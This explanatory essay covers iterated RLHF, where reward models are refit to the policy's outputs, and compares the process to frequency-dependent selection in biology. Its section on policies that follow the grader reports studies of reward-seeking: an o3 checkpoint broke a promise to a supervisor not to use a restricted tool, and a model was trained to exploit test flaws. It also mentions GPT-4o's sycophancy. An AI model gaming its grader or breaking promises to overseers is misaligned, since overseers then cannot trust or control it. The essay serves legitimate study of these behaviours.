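# Moving reward models and policy-dependent data in online reinforcement learning from human feedback

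## How a reward model is retrained on the policy's own outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system, most often a large language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour that a designer writes in advance. Nobody can write such a rule for "a helpful answer", so RLHF estimates one from human choices. People pick the better of two outputs, and a second model learns from many such picks to score any output. The language model then trains to produce high-scoring outputs.

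Developers usually repeat this process. After the language model changes, people compare its new outputs, developers refit the reward model, and the language model trains against the new scores. The scores therefore change from one round to the next, for two possible reasons. More data may give a better estimate of fixed human preferences, or the scores may depend on the language model itself, since its outputs determine what people compare. Biologists have studied this second kind of dependence in frequency-dependent selection, where the fitness of a type varies with how common the types in the population are. Whether iterated RLHF behaves similarly depends on the details of the procedure.

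### One round

The policy, written π, is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y. Training starts from a base policy, π₀, normally a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good examples are expensive, and that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

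Each round begins when developers draw prompts, sample two responses to each, and ask a person to choose between them. The best-documented early example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The choices were noisy, with Anthropic's own researchers agreeing with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

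Because judges disagree, the next step works with probabilities. The preference probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y′. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every response has a score r(x, y) and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the probability that people will prefer either one is 50%. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Chess Elo ratings convert a rating gap into a probability of winning in the same way, and Bai and colleagues put one unit of score at about 174 Elo points.

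The reward model is a network that computes r. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that returns a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the response that the judge chose and y⁻ the one that the judge rejected, this means minimising the loss

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

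with the sum running over all comparisons. Suppose the model scores one response 2 points above another. If the judge chose the higher-scoring response, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if the judge chose the other, it adds 2.13. For a single pair on which three judges in four agree, the loss is smallest when the gap equals log 3, or about 1.1.

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every response's score for a given prompt does not change the loss. Bradley-Terry scores also imply that if A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, then A beats C nine times in ten. Human judgments may not follow this pattern, in which case the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *RLHF Workflow* that the Bradley-Terry model may not capture the complexity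 of human preference, but defend it as a useful approximation that turns the problem into maximising a reward.

Policy training comes last. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Left unchecked, this tends to exploit the reward model's errors, so that the score climbs while the responses get worse (overoptimisation). The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the base policy. The policy is trained to maximise

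J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses from π, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average over the same responses of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the base policy seldom gave. The weight β sets the price.

This problem has an exact solution:

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

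The trained policy πᵣ is the base policy times exp(r/β), where r is the score, normalised so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into J turns the objective for each prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ πᵣ), which is largest when π equals πᵣ. Later sections rely on this closed form.

Suppose the base policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the trained policy gives them probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Raising all three scores by ten changes neither result, because dividing by Z cancels the added constant. The reward model's ambiguity about that constant therefore does no harm here.

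Real training only approximates the formula. The sum in Z runs over every possible text, and the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), moves the policy in small steps that may end well before the optimum. Bai and colleagues set their penalty weight at 0.001 and thought it probably had very little effect. With that weight, the closed form would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring of two responses over the other by about 22,000 for a score gap of 0.01, putting almost all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Their policies stayed fairly close to the base policy largely because training stopped, so a theorem that assumes the closed form applies to such runs only loosely.

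The closed form also makes it possible to train the policy without a separate reward model. Solving it for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the score with this scaled log ratio and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using the same loss. If optimisation were perfect, DPO and the two-step procedure would produce the same policy.

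### What changes between rounds

Let πₜ be the policy after round t. In round t, people compare responses from πₜ₋₁, developers fit a reward model rₜ, and training against rₜ gives πₜ. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the standard online loop in these three steps, with both the reward model and the policy indexed by round.

Within a round, the reward model is frozen and only the policy is trained, so the training objective has a fixed optimum, given by the closed form. Between rounds, the comparison data change, which changes the reward model. In some versions, the policy that training starts from also changes.

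The reward model is retrained because it learned from responses that the new policy no longer gives. Bai and colleagues found their reward models less reliable at high scores, where they had few comparisons, and a policy trained for high scores produces responses in that range. Training also changes the policy's output distribution greatly. Dong and colleagues inferred from Anthropic's training curves that the average ratio between the trained policy's probability for a response and the base policy's exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

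A difference between rₜ and rₜ₋₁ need not come from the policy, though. Bai and colleagues warned that their pool of crowdworkers changed over the project and that the quality of the workers had probably improved. These changes would have altered the reward model even if the policy had stayed the same.

### Three design choices

Developers can fit rₜ to the latest comparisons alone or to everything collected so far. If they use only the latest, rₜ depends on the past only through πₜ₋₁. If they pool, rₜ depends on data from every earlier policy, and after ten rounds of equal size the latest policy supplies a tenth of the data. Most published versions pool. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that adds one fresh comparison at a time to a growing dataset and refits to the whole of it. Anthropic's final helpfulness data consisted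 of 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from a stage in which a reward model picked the best of several samples (usually 16) before workers saw them, and 22,000 from policies that had been through RLHF. Responses from RLHF policies made up less than a fifth of the last reward models' training data.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) tested training the reward model on older comparisons, on comparisons between outputs of the updated policy and its predecessor, and on both. Training on both produced the best policy, while training on only the newer comparisons made the reward model slightly worse. The experiments covered only two rounds, so they are weak evidence about a process that runs for ten.

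**Restarting or continuing.** Each round can train afresh from the base policy or carry on from the previous one. Bai and colleagues restarted. They remarked that their use of "online" departed from the usual one, because they trained a new model in each iteration where others would go on training the same one. What matters more in theory is which policy the KL penalty refers to. If it always refers to π₀, the closed form depends on the latest reward model alone, and the starting point makes no difference to a run that reaches the optimum. If the penalty refers to the previous policy, the closed form applies repeatedly and the scores add up:

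πₜ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + … + rₜ(x, y)) / β).

In the example with A, B and C, if the reward model never changes and β is 1, C has a probability of 0.53 after one round. After a second round that starts from the first round's result, C has a probability of 0.80, the same as if β had been 0.5 from the beginning. Because the policy can change this much under a fixed reward model, a policy that keeps changing is weak evidence that the reward model is changing too.

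The reward model can be retrained in separate rounds or updated continuously. In separate rounds, the policy has time to approach the optimum for one frozen reward model before the next version replaces it. Under continuous updating, the reward model changes while the policy trains, and the policy may never come close to the optimum for any version. Applying results from one regime to the other therefore requires further argument.

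### From 2017 to current practice

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to deep networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. The policy trained while people compared one- to two-second video clips of its recent behaviour and the researchers refitted the reward model to all the judgments so far. They noted that the reward function might be "non-stationary", so they chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. Bai and colleagues retrained in distinct rounds instead. They mixed new comparisons with old, trained new reward models and policies, gave those policies to the crowdworkers, and repeated this roughly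 every week for about five weeks. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Meta used five rounds of preference data for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1, and Nvidia used four for Nemotron.

By 2025 and 2026, descriptions of the method normally included repeated data collection. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the production pipeline seldom consists of a single pass. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth delivery. The working assumption is that the best comparisons come from the current family of models. Lambert adds that the need for such data is not well documented, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows how the latest models balance human and AI judgments. The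 balance matters because an AI judge can be frozen. Dong and colleagues, who could not afford human labels, used a fixed preference model in place of people in every round.

Some companies now run this loop on data from their own users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-suggestion model and collect data for the next training step. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor reports a cycle of about five hours, or several versions a day. Daily Dose of Data Science dates that account to March 2026 and gives examples of the signals, such as whether a user kept a suggested edit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also uses feedback from its users. Its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* names thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals that shape its models, and a follow-up post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, describes an update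 that added these ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI released that update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. Clicks and ratings of single responses are not pairwise comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit does not describe these systems exactly. The process is still circular, because users can react only to what the current model shows them.

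Methods without a separate reward model also train on the policy's own outputs. According to *SIRI* (2025), iterative training is widely used for preference alignment, and its examples include versions of DPO that generate new pairs in every iteration. One of them adds both preferred and rejected responses to a growing dataset. Another, SPIN, keeps a fixed set of human-written responses as the preferred ones and draws only the rejected responses from the current model. Chen and colleagues combine the two fitting steps of their loop into a single policy update, which uses all comparisons to date and the ratio to a fixed reference policy. This procedure has no reward network, but it still defines a score equal to β log(πₜ / π₀) up to a constant for each prompt, and every round re-estimates that score from responses that earlier policies produced.

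## Three senses in which an objective can be fixed

Each round of iterated RLHF gives every response a new score. Whether the process still has a single objective depends on what has to stay the same: the score of each response, the value of each policy as a whole, or only the wording of the goal.

To keep sampling noise out of the definitions, let r(x, y; π) be the score that response y would receive after unlimited comparisons between responses from policy π, with the guidelines and the pool of judges held constant. This score is the target of a round, and the reward model rₜ estimates it from limited data.

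A process has a fixed response score if a single function r* gives the target for every policy:

r(x, y; π) = r*(x, y) + c(x; π).

The extra term c may vary with the prompt and the policy, but not with the response. If human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model is flexible enough to represent them, the true reward is such a function.

A process has a fixed policy score if a single function F assigns each policy a number and always agrees with the targets about which responses are better. This means that moving a little of a policy π's probability from response y′ to response y raises F whenever r(x, y; π) is greater than r(x, y′; π), and lowers F whenever it is smaller. Any process with a fixed response score r* also has a fixed policy score, which is the average of r* over the policy's responses.

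The reverse does not hold. Suppose developers want a chatbot to vary its answers to "suggest a name for a cat", and value a policy by F, the chance that two independent answers differ. If there are only two names, A and B, and A has probability p, then F = 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Leaving the KL penalty aside, no fixed response scores would lead training to p = 0.5. The average score p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(B) is a straight line in p, so it peaks at p = 0 or p = 1, unless the two scores tie and every p is equally good. To increase F, training has to score A above B when p < 0.5 and below B when p > 0.5, even though F itself never changes.

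A related question in biology is whether evolution has an optimisation principle, a fixed function that it maximises under any constraint on the traits. A policy score could also include the policy's effect on the next reward model.

In the weakest sense, an objective is fixed if its description stays the same, as with "whatever the current reward model scores highly". The description picks out a score function in each round, and that function may change without limit, much as "the reigning champion" names different people in different years. The training process of every iterated RLHF run has a fixed objective in this sense because developers always train against the latest reward model, so the description doesn't help predict where the policy will end up. By contrast, attributing this objective to the trained policy is a substantive claim, because the policy may or may not have learned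 to produce whatever its grader rewards.

### Changes that leave the trained policy alone

The closed form implies that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the trained policy unchanged, which is why the definition of a fixed response score allows the term c(x; π).

Some rewards depend on the policy only through such a constant. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. That average rises as the policy improves, so a response that once scored above it may later score below it. The differences in score between responses stay the same, and so does the optimum.

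Multiplying every score by a constant changes the trained policy in the same way as changing β. If judges become more consistent, so that nine in ten agree on a pair where three in four did before, the fitted score gap doubles from log 3 to log 9. Since exp(2r/β) = exp(r/(β/2)), doubling every score is equivalent to halving β, which moves the policy further in the same direction.

Stretching some reward gaps between responses more than others has no such equivalent. Without a KL penalty, this would not matter as long as the ranking stayed the same, because the optimal policy would still put all its probability on the top response. With a penalty, the trained policy depends on the size of every gap, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can produce different policies.

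### Changes from outside and changes that the policy causes

The reward function in a round depends on the policy that supplied the responses and on other factors, including the guidelines, the judges and luck in sampling. We can write this as rₜ = G(πₜ₋₁, hₜ), where h stands for all the other factors. If developers pool data across rounds, G also takes the earlier policies. An outside change is a change in h. A policy-caused change is one that would occur if π changed and h did not.

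Only a change caused by the policy resembles frequency-dependent selection, in which a type can lose its advantage because it has become common. A drought can also reverse which plants do best, but it would do so whatever the mix of plants. The turnover among Anthropic's crowdworkers was an outside change, like a drought, since the workers would have come and gone whichever model they were rating.

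Some changes look like outside changes but are caused by the policy. Suppose a policy learns to flatter, and developers respond with a guideline that tells judges to mark flattery down. This change is policy-caused, because the developers would not have written the guideline if the policy had not flattered. If they had planned it months earlier, it would be an outside change. A record of one run is often not enough to distinguish the two, because the policy, the judges and the guidelines all change together. A cleaner test would have the same judges compare responses from the old policy and from the new one in the same week, and would train a separate reward model on each set.

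An identity from evolutionary biology helps with the bookkeeping. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for a policy in training. Let s be any numerical property of a response, let Δs be the change in that property for a given response, and let ω be the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. Then

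change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs],

where the covariance and the expectation run over responses from the old policy. The first term, selection, captures the shift of probability between responses. The second, transmission, captures the change in the property of each response.

If s is the reward score, the selection term measures the effect of changes in the policy, and the transmission term measures the effect of changes in the reward model. In the example with A, B and C, training at β = 1 raises the average score from 0.70 to 1.35, so the selection term is 0.65. If the next reward model lowers C's score from 2 to 1.5, the transmission term is −0.26, and the average has risen by 0.39 over the two steps. Adding 10 to every new score would add 10 to the transmission term without affecting training, so the scores need a fixed zero point, such as the average score of some reference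 set of responses. Even then, a nonzero transmission term shows only that the scores changed, not why.

Soubki and colleagues also show how much a policy can change under a frozen reward. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, they rewarded a hidden quality and tracked a correlated trait that was not itself rewarded. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, although the reward function was the same in every run. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation.

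### Three short cases

**A noisy estimate that improves.** If three in four judges prefer one response to another, the true gap between the two response scores is log 3, or about 1.10. With 16 comparisons, the most likely count is 12 wins, but 11 and 13 are nearly as likely, and they give fitted gaps of 0.79 and 1.47. With 1,600 comparisons, the fitted gap usually falls between 1.04 and 1.16. The reward model changes in every round, and the policy affects those changes by determining which responses people compare. The response score is still fixed, because the estimates approach a target that does not depend on the policy.

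The guideline that judges follow may be rewritten during a run. For example, three in four judges might prefer the longer of two responses under a guideline that favours thorough answers, but only one in four under a new guideline that favours brevity. Each guideline defines its own fixed response score, but no single score covers the whole run. The change comes from outside the training process, and the target is fixed again once the change is over. Pooling data from before and after the change can still distort the reward model. With equal numbers of comparisons from each period, the longer response wins half the time, so the reward model scores the two responses equally, which matches neither guideline.

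**A win rate against the policy.** The score of a response can instead be its average preference probability against responses drawn from the current policy. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Against the base policy, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their win rates are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. Against the policy trained at β = 1 in the earlier example, which gives C a probability of 0.53, they are 0.23, 0.42 and 0.64. All three fall because the opposing responses are better on average. A uniform fall would not matter, but the gap between B and C widens from 0.19 to 0.22, while the gap between A and B narrows from 0.21 to 0.19. With β = 0.1, the first set of win rates multiplies the odds of C over B by 6.7, and the second by 8.7.

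So the win rate is not a fixed response score, but it does have a fixed policy score, the average true reward. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the response with the higher true reward has the higher win rate against any policy, and moving probability to it from the other response always raises the average true reward.

That guarantee no longer holds if preferences are cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. As a policy moves directly from always answering A to always answering C, C's win rate against it stays 0.25 above A's. A fixed policy score would therefore have to be higher for "always C" than for "always A". By the same reasoning, it would have to be higher for "always B" than for "always C", and for "always A" than for "always B". No function can satisfy all three conditions, so only the description "beats the current policy" stays fixed.

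### Non-stationary rewards in reinforcement learning

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. A reward is non-stationary if the same action in the same situation earns different rewards at different times. This definition covers changes caused by the policy as well as changes caused by something outside it.

Research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, does distinguish these two kinds of change. In a "restless" bandit, an option's payoff drifts whether or not the learner chooses it. In a "rested" bandit, an option's payoff changes only when the learner chooses it, as when a joke becomes less funny with retelling.

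A non-stationary reward makes stored information out of date. Many algorithms store past experience with the reward it earned, or keep running estimates of how much reward each action eventually brings. After the reward model is updated, these stored rewards and estimates still reflect the old model. Policy-gradient methods are less affected because they adjust the policy using fresh samples scored by the current reward model. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms of this kind.

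Relabelling deals with the same problem in algorithms that reuse old experience. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, recomputes the reward of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. If the old model scored a stored clip at 2 and the new one scores it at 0.5, the learner then trains on 0.5.

Both remedies help the policy adapt to the latest reward model, and neither depends on why the model changed. Adapting is enough if the change was external, but if the policy caused it, adapting changes the policy again and may change the reward again. An algorithm can therefore handle a non-stationary reward well in the usual sense while its own policy updates keep changing that reward.

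### Policies that follow the grader

A trained policy could itself have a goal whose description stays fixed, such as earning high reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines an "X-seeker" as a pattern in a model that favours the actions it believes will lead to X. The definition is meant for predicting behaviour from inputs and does not assume belief-like mechanisms inside the network. If developers changed what they reward, a reward-seeker that learned of the change could alter its behaviour before any further training, whereas a policy that had only acquired the rewarded habits would behave as before.

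Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, turned this difference into a measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards a certain feature, such as a particular style of Python loop, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The other copy was trained on documents that reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy's outputs show the feature. The contrast matters because a model trained only on documents about what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing, and adopt the feature to please them.

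They applied the method to several checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then cannot finish its task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

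As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. On one coding-style feature, its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Still, the growth over training may be particular to o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not find it.

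Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had read about a grader and compared checkpoints from a single run. They describe no retraining of a reward model. Their results support the idea that a policy can follow a fixed description, at least in o3's case. The results do not show how that description changes over rounds of human comparisons, or whether the policy causes the change.

*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason why training might favour such a policy. Its toy model leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it starts out rare. A habit such as always adding a certain check to code increases reward in only some environments, whereas working out what the grader rewards can increase it in all of them. Training on a succession of different reward models might favour reward-seeking in the same way, but this is a conjecture.

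Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework is about the policy's traits, so its findings apply to iterated RLHF only to the extent that they still hold when developers refit the reward model to the policy's outputs.

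## Frequency-dependent selection and when evolution maximises something

Frequency-dependent selection is the biological counterpart of a reward that changes because the policy changed. The fitness of a type, such as a body size or a way of behaving, is the rate at which individuals of that type multiply. In the simplest models of evolution, each type has a fixed fitness and the fittest type takes over, so evolution maximises fitness. *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games* (Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues, 2001) restricts this picture to frequency-independent selection. Under frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on the mix of types, so it changes as the population evolves.

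*Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection* (Bourrat, 2020) gives the example of harmless butterflies that resemble a poisonous species. While the mimics are rare, most predators that eat a butterfly with the shared pattern get a poisonous one and avoid the pattern afterwards. As mimics become common, more predators get a harmless one, so the pattern gives less protection.

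If crowding halves every type's number of offspring, selection is unaffected because the types' relative success stays the same. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, explain that the textbook equations for gene frequencies need a feedback like this, which reduces every type's offspring by the same factor, to keep the population from growing forever. The feedback subtracts the same amount from every type's growth rate, much as adding a constant to every reward score for a prompt leaves the trained policy unchanged.

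### The hawk-dove game

The standard worked example is the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith used to study contests between animals. Two animals find a resource worth 2. A hawk fights for it, while a dove shares with another dove and retreats from a hawk. When two hawks fight, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets −4. Each is equally likely to win, so the average payoff is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Payoffs add to a baseline number of offspring, so a negative payoff means fewer offspring than the baseline.

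| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the share of hawks. With random meetings, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. The hawk's advantage is 1 − 2p, so hawks do better when they make up less than half the population, and doves do better when hawks make up more than half. From either side, the population moves to p = 0.5 and stays there.

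| Share of hawks, p | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Mean payoff | p − p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The mean payoff is 1 − 2p². When a few hawks appear among doves, selection favours them, and as they spread the mean payoff falls from its maximum of 1 to 0.5.

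No fixed response score, in the sense of the previous section, can rank hawks and doves. If hawks had the higher score, they would spread at every p, but they decline when p is above one half. If doves had the higher score, hawks could never invade, but they can. Equal scores would leave every mixture unchanged, which the decline above one half also rules out.

Selection does increase a fixed function of the population's composition, p − p². The function's slope is 1 − 2p, which equals the hawk's advantage, so it rises whenever selection changes the mixture and peaks at p = 0.5. (The measure of variety in the cat-name example was twice this function.) But p − p² is not a payoff, and it can rise without making anyone better off. It is zero both in a population of doves, where the mean payoff is 1, and in a population of hawks, where the mean payoff is −1.

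Such a function always exists for two types, and we can construct it by adding up one type's advantage as its share grows from zero. It may not exist for three or more types, as with the cyclic preferences in the previous section.

Meszéna and colleagues note that selection on a fixed landscape should end with a common type that does better than rare variants, whereas frequency-dependent selection in games like hawk-dove should end with a mixture of types that all do equally well. They cite field studies that support each prediction in suitable conditions.

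### Fisher's deterioration of the environment

The falling mean payoff appears to contradict a well-known theorem about selection. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher stated that a population's mean fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much individuals differ in fitness for inherited reasons. A variance cannot be negative, so this seems to imply that mean fitness never falls, but Fisher knew that it can and constructed an example himself. George Price, whose equation the previous section used, reconciled the theorem with such falls in 1972. The philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that, on Price's reading, the theorem covers only the change that would occur if each gene kept its current average effect on fitness.

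Selection also alters the conditions in which each type lives. Fisher called the rest of the change in mean fitness the "deterioration of the environment", where the environment includes other members of the population as well as things like the climate.

The hawk-dove game shows both parts. Suppose hawks spread from 10% of the population to 20%. At 10%, a hawk earned 1.7 and a dove 0.9, so the mean was 0.98. With those payoffs unchanged, the larger share of hawks would have raised the mean to 1.06. But at 20%, a hawk earns only 1.4 and a dove 0.8, so the mean is 0.92. The direct effect of selection is +0.08 and the deterioration is −0.14. These are the selection and transmission terms of Price's equation, with payoff as the property of interest.

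Fisher's equality holds at each instant. If types grow at rates equal to their payoffs, then at 10% hawks the variance in payoff is 0.058, and the direct effect of selection raises the mean payoff at that rate. The deterioration, which is the fall in payoffs as hawks spread, lowers the mean at a rate of 0.086, so overall it falls at about 0.029. At 50% hawks the two payoffs are equal, so the variance and both effects are zero.

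Birch objects to calling the direct part "the change due to natural selection", because selection also causes part of the deterioration by changing the mixture of types and therefore the payoffs. Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, had suggested in 2008 that the direct part is the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that the environment cannot stay constant under selection when fitness depends on frequency, because selection changes the mixture and hence the environment.

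Iterated RLHF differs on this point because the reward model stays frozen within a round. The direct effect therefore appears as a rise in the average score, and any deterioration comes with the next refit. Scores can rise within every round without any lasting gain across rounds, just as hawks can keep spreading while the mean payoff falls.

### The theorem of Metz, Mylius and Diekmann

The hawk-dove game has no fixed score for its types, but many models in ecology do. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gives the exact condition that separates the two cases.

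Fitness here is a function ρ(X, E) of a type's traits X and its environment E. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its births and deaths, including the number and types of its neighbours. The value of ρ is the long-run average rate at which a small group of type X would grow in E.

The environment in turn depends on the established population, the residents. Let E(X) be the environment that a population of type X creates once it has settled down. In that environment the residents' own growth is zero:

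ρ(X, E(X)) = 0.

Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) prove in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that evolution cannot raise the long-run growth rate of the resident population. An established population neither dies out nor grows without limit, so its average growth rate per individual must be zero, both before and after one type replaces another. If evolution maximises something, it must be some other quantity.

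A rare mutant Y lives in the environment E(X) that the residents have made. It can spread if ρ(Y, E(X)) is positive and dies out if it is negative, so whether it can invade depends only on the sign. Evolution stops at a type that no available mutant can invade, which biologists call an evolutionarily stable strategy.

An optimisation principle is a function ψ of the traits that evolution maximises under any constraint on those traits. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that without the words "any constraint", one could work out where evolution ends, choose any function that peaks there and call it an optimisation principle, although it would predict nothing new.

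The theorem is that an optimisation principle exists exactly when the traits affect the sign of fitness through a single number, ψ(X), and a higher ψ(X) always helps. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, the journal version, put this condition in one formula:

sign ρ(X, E) = sign(ψ(X) + φ(E)).

Here ψ(X) measures the quality of the type and φ(E) the quality of the environment. A type grows if its quality more than makes up for the harshness of its environment. The better of two types must therefore be better in every environment that some resident population could create. "Better" means that it can grow wherever the worse type can at least maintain its numbers, but it need not grow faster in every environment.

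A standard model of competition shows the difference. *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties* (Rohr and Loeuille, 2022) considers types that grow at the rate r − αN, where r is the growth rate in an empty habitat, N is the number of individuals, and α is how much each individual slows growth. Suppose type 1 has r = 2 and α = 1, and type 2 has r = 3 and α = 2. When N = 0.5, type 2 grows faster, at 2 against 1.5. But type 2 alone settles at N = 1.5, where type 1 still grows at 0.5 and can invade. Type 1 alone settles at N = 2, where type 2 shrinks at a rate of 1. Type 1 therefore wins, as predicted by its higher value of ψ = r/α, which is 2 against 1.5. The quality of the environment is φ = −N, because r/α − N always has the same sign as r − αN.

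For one direction of the proof, suppose the formula holds and Y has a higher ψ than the resident X. In X's environment E, ψ(X) + φ(E) is zero because residents do not grow, so ψ(Y) + φ(E) is positive and Y can invade. Each successful invasion therefore raises ψ.

The other direction uses the proviso about constraints. Suppose ψ is an optimisation principle, and allow only two types, X and Y. Maximising ψ picks the right outcome for every such pair only if Y's growth among residents of type X has the same sign as ψ(Y) − ψ(X). Setting φ(E(X)) equal to −ψ(X) then gives the formula.

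The same construction shows that whenever evolution maximises a quality of the type, it minimises a quality of the environment. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with birds that compete for 100 nest sites. Only birds with a site breed, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. If each breeder raises 3 young, then 0.5 × 100 × 4 = 200 birds compete for the sites each spring. A mutant that gathers food better and raises 4 young increases by a factor of 0.5 × 100 × 5/200 = 1.25 a year and takes over. Afterwards 250 birds compete, and the chance of getting a site falls from one half to two fifths. Each breeder now raises more young, but the population's growth rate is still zero. All types face the same extra competition, so their ranking never changes.

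The hawk-dove game doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Invasion fitness here is a strategy's payoff minus the residents' mean payoff, so residents have a fitness of zero. A hawk among doves has a fitness of 2 − 1 = 1, and a dove among hawks has a fitness of 0 − (−1) = 1. Each can invade the other, so an optimisation principle would have to rank each above the other, which is impossible.

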